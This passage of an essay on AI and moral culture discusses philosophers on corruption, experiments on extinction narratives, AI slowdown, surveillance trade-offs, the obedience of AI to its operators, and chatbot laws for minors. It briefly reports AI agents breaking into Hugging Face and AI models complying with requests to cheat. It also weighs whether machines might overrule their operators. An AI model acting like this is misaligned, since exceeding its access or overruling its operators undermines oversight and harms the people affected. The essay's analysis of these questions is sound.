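Some philosophers would reject the whole calculation. In Plato's *Gorgias*, Polus, a young teacher of rhetoric, praises Archelaus, who murdered several relatives to become king of Macedon, and says everyone would like to be in his place. Socrates replies that doing wrong is worse for a person than suffering it, and that a tyrant who escapes punishment is the most wretched of all.

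Polus admits that doing wrong is more shameful than suffering it. Socrates replies that if one thing is more shameful than another, it must be either more painful or more harmful. Doing wrong is not more painful, since the victim suffers more, so it must be more harmful and therefore worse. The weak point is that Polus never asks who is harmed. An act could be shameful because of what it does to the victim or the city, even if the tyrant who commits it enjoys his life.

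Later in the dialogue, Socrates discusses a ship's pilot who brings his passengers safely across the sea. The pilot charges a small fare and doesn't boast, because he can't tell which of them he has helped by keeping them from drowning. He leaves them no better than they were when they boarded, and Socrates thinks a man with an incurably corrupt soul would be better off dead. On this view, an engineer who saves humanity from extinction is like the pilot, and whether the rescue was worth anything depends on what sort of people she saved.

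Other traditions have made similar claims. John Henry Newman, the nineteenth-century English cardinal, wrote that the Catholic Church thinks it better for the sun and moon to fall from the sky and for everyone on earth to starve than for one person to commit a single minor sin. In the *Analects*, a pupil asks Confucius what a government needs, and he names food, weapons and the people's trust. When the pupil presses him on which he would give up first, Confucius chooses weapons, and then food. He explains that everyone has always had to die, but a people without trust cannot stand.

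These passages are a good answer to the idea that cultural damage must be minor because nobody dies of it. They also show that the sum rests on an assumption, that moral corruption can be measured on the same scale as comfort or health, so that enough of one outweighs the other. But Socrates was talking about how a person should choose between doing wrong and suffering it herself. An official who let millions of people die so that the survivors would be nobler would be doing a terrible wrong to those who died, and Socrates would probably object. Most of what the critics of AI fear is also far milder than tyranny, such as letting a chatbot write a letter of condolence, which may be a loss but isn't an injustice.

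A government that refuses to weigh virtue against other goods still sets priorities. If a legislature spends its whole session on AI companions and never gets to AI weapons, it has ranked them, whether it meant to or not. Confucius ranked his three goods when his pupil made him choose. Thomas Aquinas, who belonged to the same tradition as Newman, thought that human law should not forbid every vice, but mainly those that hurt others, such as murder and theft, because no society could survive if it allowed them. A person can believe that moral corruption is the worst thing that could happen to her and still want the police to work on murders first.

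### Does talk of extinction distract people?

One could argue that such rankings are themselves harmful, because people who hear about extinction stop worrying about smaller harms. *Nature* made this complaint in a 2023 editorial, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes as saying that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the complaint into steps and questions most of them. For example, critics say that talk of extinction has increased the hype and investment around AI, but ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the talk of extinction.

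*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments on how such narratives affect individuals. The experiments ran in 2024 with 10,800 people in total, most American and the rest British. Some participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity, while others read about its immediate harms, such as bias, or about its benefits. A control group read nothing. Everyone then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were, or how much they would matter.

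In the first and third experiments, people who had read about extinction rated AI as more capable of causing it, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not become consistently less worried about immediate harms, and in the first experiment they rated AI as slightly more capable of causing those too. The second experiment partly supported the critics, because people who read the extinction headlines expected the impact of immediate harms to be 0.42 points smaller on a ten-point scale. That difference was just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests, and it didn't recur in the third experiment, which had 4,800 participants. Every group in that experiment thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

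Five headlines is little exposure, and talk of extinction could affect more than public worry. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. There is a little evidence on research. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a study that criticises the field for ignoring harms to Black people, found that only 28 of 2,182 papers on AI safety, or 1.3 per cent, were about catastrophic risk. This suggests that papers on catastrophic risk haven't displaced much other safety research, though talk of extinction could have distracted researchers in other ways.

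Hoes and Gilardi also didn't ask about moral erosion. Bias and lost jobs have victims who can complain, which may be why people keep them in mind. A slow loss of patience or judgment might be easier to forget after a frightening headline. But fears of cultural damage and catastrophe can also reinforce each other, as when Miller appealed to marriage and religion to interest conservatives in halting superintelligence.

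### How far slowing down would help both

Slower progress is the obvious remedy for people who fear both cultural damage and catastrophe. It would give engineers more time to learn how to control AI, and schools and families more time to decide what to hand over to it. Many Americans seem to want this. *Human Flourishing in the Age of AI* (Thayer, 2026), a paper for the America First Policy Institute, cites a survey in which 63 per cent of adults said AI was advancing too quickly and 2 per cent said too slowly.

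However, conservatives who worry about the human person don't all agree on what to do about AI. The Heritage Foundation's *Technology and the Human Person* (2026) warns that AI could erode children's attention and moral formation and that a future without work would almost certainly be dystopian. Yet it rejects calls to "pause" AI, on the grounds that America has to stay ahead of China. It also objects to a patchwork of state laws and advises policymakers not to act before asking questions. It recommends giving parents more power and setting age-appropriate limits, but otherwise mostly describes problems. Thayer is more specific and wants age checks, parental oversight of AI companions and stronger antitrust enforcement.

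People who agree on slowing down AI may still disagree about what to slow. Dung's argument supports delaying the training of more powerful systems, while Boyd's supports delaying the spread of existing ones into homes, schools and churches. If a company stopped training new models but spent the next year putting its current chatbot into every classroom, the pause would do little for character. Keeping its newest model from the public would likewise do little for safety if the company used that model to build a stronger one.

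Competition makes either kind of delay difficult. The experts in Saeri and colleagues' study rated competition among the most severe risks, because a company that slows down bears the loss alone while everybody shares the benefit. A rule that bound all companies would solve this within one country, but not between America and China.

### Monitoring and obedience

Some measures against catastrophe could make soft despotism more likely. A government that wanted to stop anyone from building a dangerous AI or using one to design a disease might monitor large data centres, license developers, and read what people ask their chatbots. Suppose such a programme halved the 2 per cent chance of catastrophe in the invented example, which would reduce the expected loss by 0.1. If it also raised the chance of permanent cultural damage by more than about 7 percentage points, it would do more harm than good.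 If the damage lasted only two centuries, the threshold would be 33 points.

The threat to privacy therefore depends greatly on what officials watch. They learn almost nothing about private life by inspecting a few dozen data centres, but reading everyone's conversations gives them the detailed knowledge of small matters that Tocqueville feared. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) warns that people could also misuse companies' techniques for aligning AI. A government that can make a model refuse to explain nerve gas can probably also make it refuse to discuss a massacre. The paper still opposes a halt to alignment research, because unaligned AI would be dangerous too.

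Obedience is an even harder case. An AI that always obeys its operators will not seize power for itself. But rulers have always needed people to carry out their orders, and sometimes those people have refused. On the night of 9 November 1989, Harald Jäger, the officer in charge of a crossing at the Berlin Wall, opened the gate to a growing crowd without authorisation. A perfectly obedient machine would have kept it shut. Köbis and colleagues found the same difference on a small scale, with human agents refusing to cheat far more often than AI models did.

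Developers could give machines a conscience, but a machine that overrules its operators for moral reasons is close to what safety researchers fear. A compromise is to let the machine refuse orders but not resist its operators. A soldier who refuses to fire on a crowd but lets himself be arrested has disobeyed without taking over the army. Anthropic's constitution for Claude takes a similar approach. This compromise protects people from the machine better than it protects them from the government. If a soldier refuses, the army has to find another, who may have the same scruples, but it can retrain a machine that refuses or buy one without scruples. A country that wants refusal to remain a check on its rulers may therefore have to keep people in some jobs that machines could do more cheaply.

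### Laws on human-like chatbots

American states have concentrated on children. On 28 October 2026 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a law that bans a dozen "unsafe" features in chatbots that talk to anyone under eighteen, according to the Associated Press' *New York Enacts Ban on 'Unsafe' Chatbot Behavior With Kids* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state's attorney general can sue companies that break it, and penalties could include shutting a chatbot down.

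According to Legal 500's *New York Enacts AI Chatbot Safeguards For Minors* (2026), the law covers not just AI companions but most generative AI that converses with users and adapts to them, with exceptions for uses such as customer service. A chatbot may not tell children that it is alive, claim a relationship with them, flatter them, or encourage them to keep their conversations secret. It also may not bring up personal matters that they mentioned in an earlier session.

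New York's proposed law is close to what moral critics of AI would recommend, and it protects children, for whom their case is strongest. But the law doesn't define flattery, as The Indian Express notes in *How New York's proposed law restricts AI chatbot interaction with children*, and an industry group has called its language vague. The law also bars chatbots from presenting anything as their own opinion, so a fifteen-year-old who asks whether he was cruel to his sister may get a list of considerations when he needs to be told that he was. And a rule against flattery doesn't stop a chatbot from writing all his essays.

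California took a different approach in September 2026, requiring developers to assess the risks their chatbots pose to children, show how they tried to remove those risks, and submit to an independent audit. This gives companies more freedom over design but depends on auditors who can recognise the harm. Congress has not settled the matter. The House passed a package on children's online safety in June, and in August a Senate committee advanced its own proposals, which also covered chatbots. Senator Rand Paul then blocked a quick vote on the main Senate bill before the autumn recess. He argued that its duty of care would turn platforms into content moderators directed by the government, according to Biometric Update's *KOSA stalls in Senate as age assurance moves into online safety debate*. His argument is a version of the liberal objection to the state as guardian.

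China's rules on human-like AI services, which date from July 2026, show why liberals worry. The draft that its internet regulator published in December 2025 was meant to protect adults too. It required providers to assess users' emotions and dependence, to intervene if users seemed addicted, and to train their systems on data that reflected "core socialist values". A provider that followed these instructions might help some lonely people, but it would also have to monitor its customers' feelings under a government that decides which values they should hear.

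None of these limits on human-like AI would do much about loss of control. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were not posing as friends, and a company could obey the New York law perfectly and still lose control of its most powerful system. Making every AI agent controllable also wouldn't stop Celeste from preferring Max to a man with ordinary faults.

A few measures would help with both dangers. Since 2013 the American aviation regulator has encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions allow, because pilots who rely on automation can get out of practice. A benefits office that uses AI could similarly have its staff decide one case in twenty before they see the machine's answer. The staff would stay in practice at judging cases, and their supervisors could compare the two sets of decisions to find out when the machine had started to go wrong. Those cases would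 take longer, and a minister under pressure to save money might well cut the practice first.
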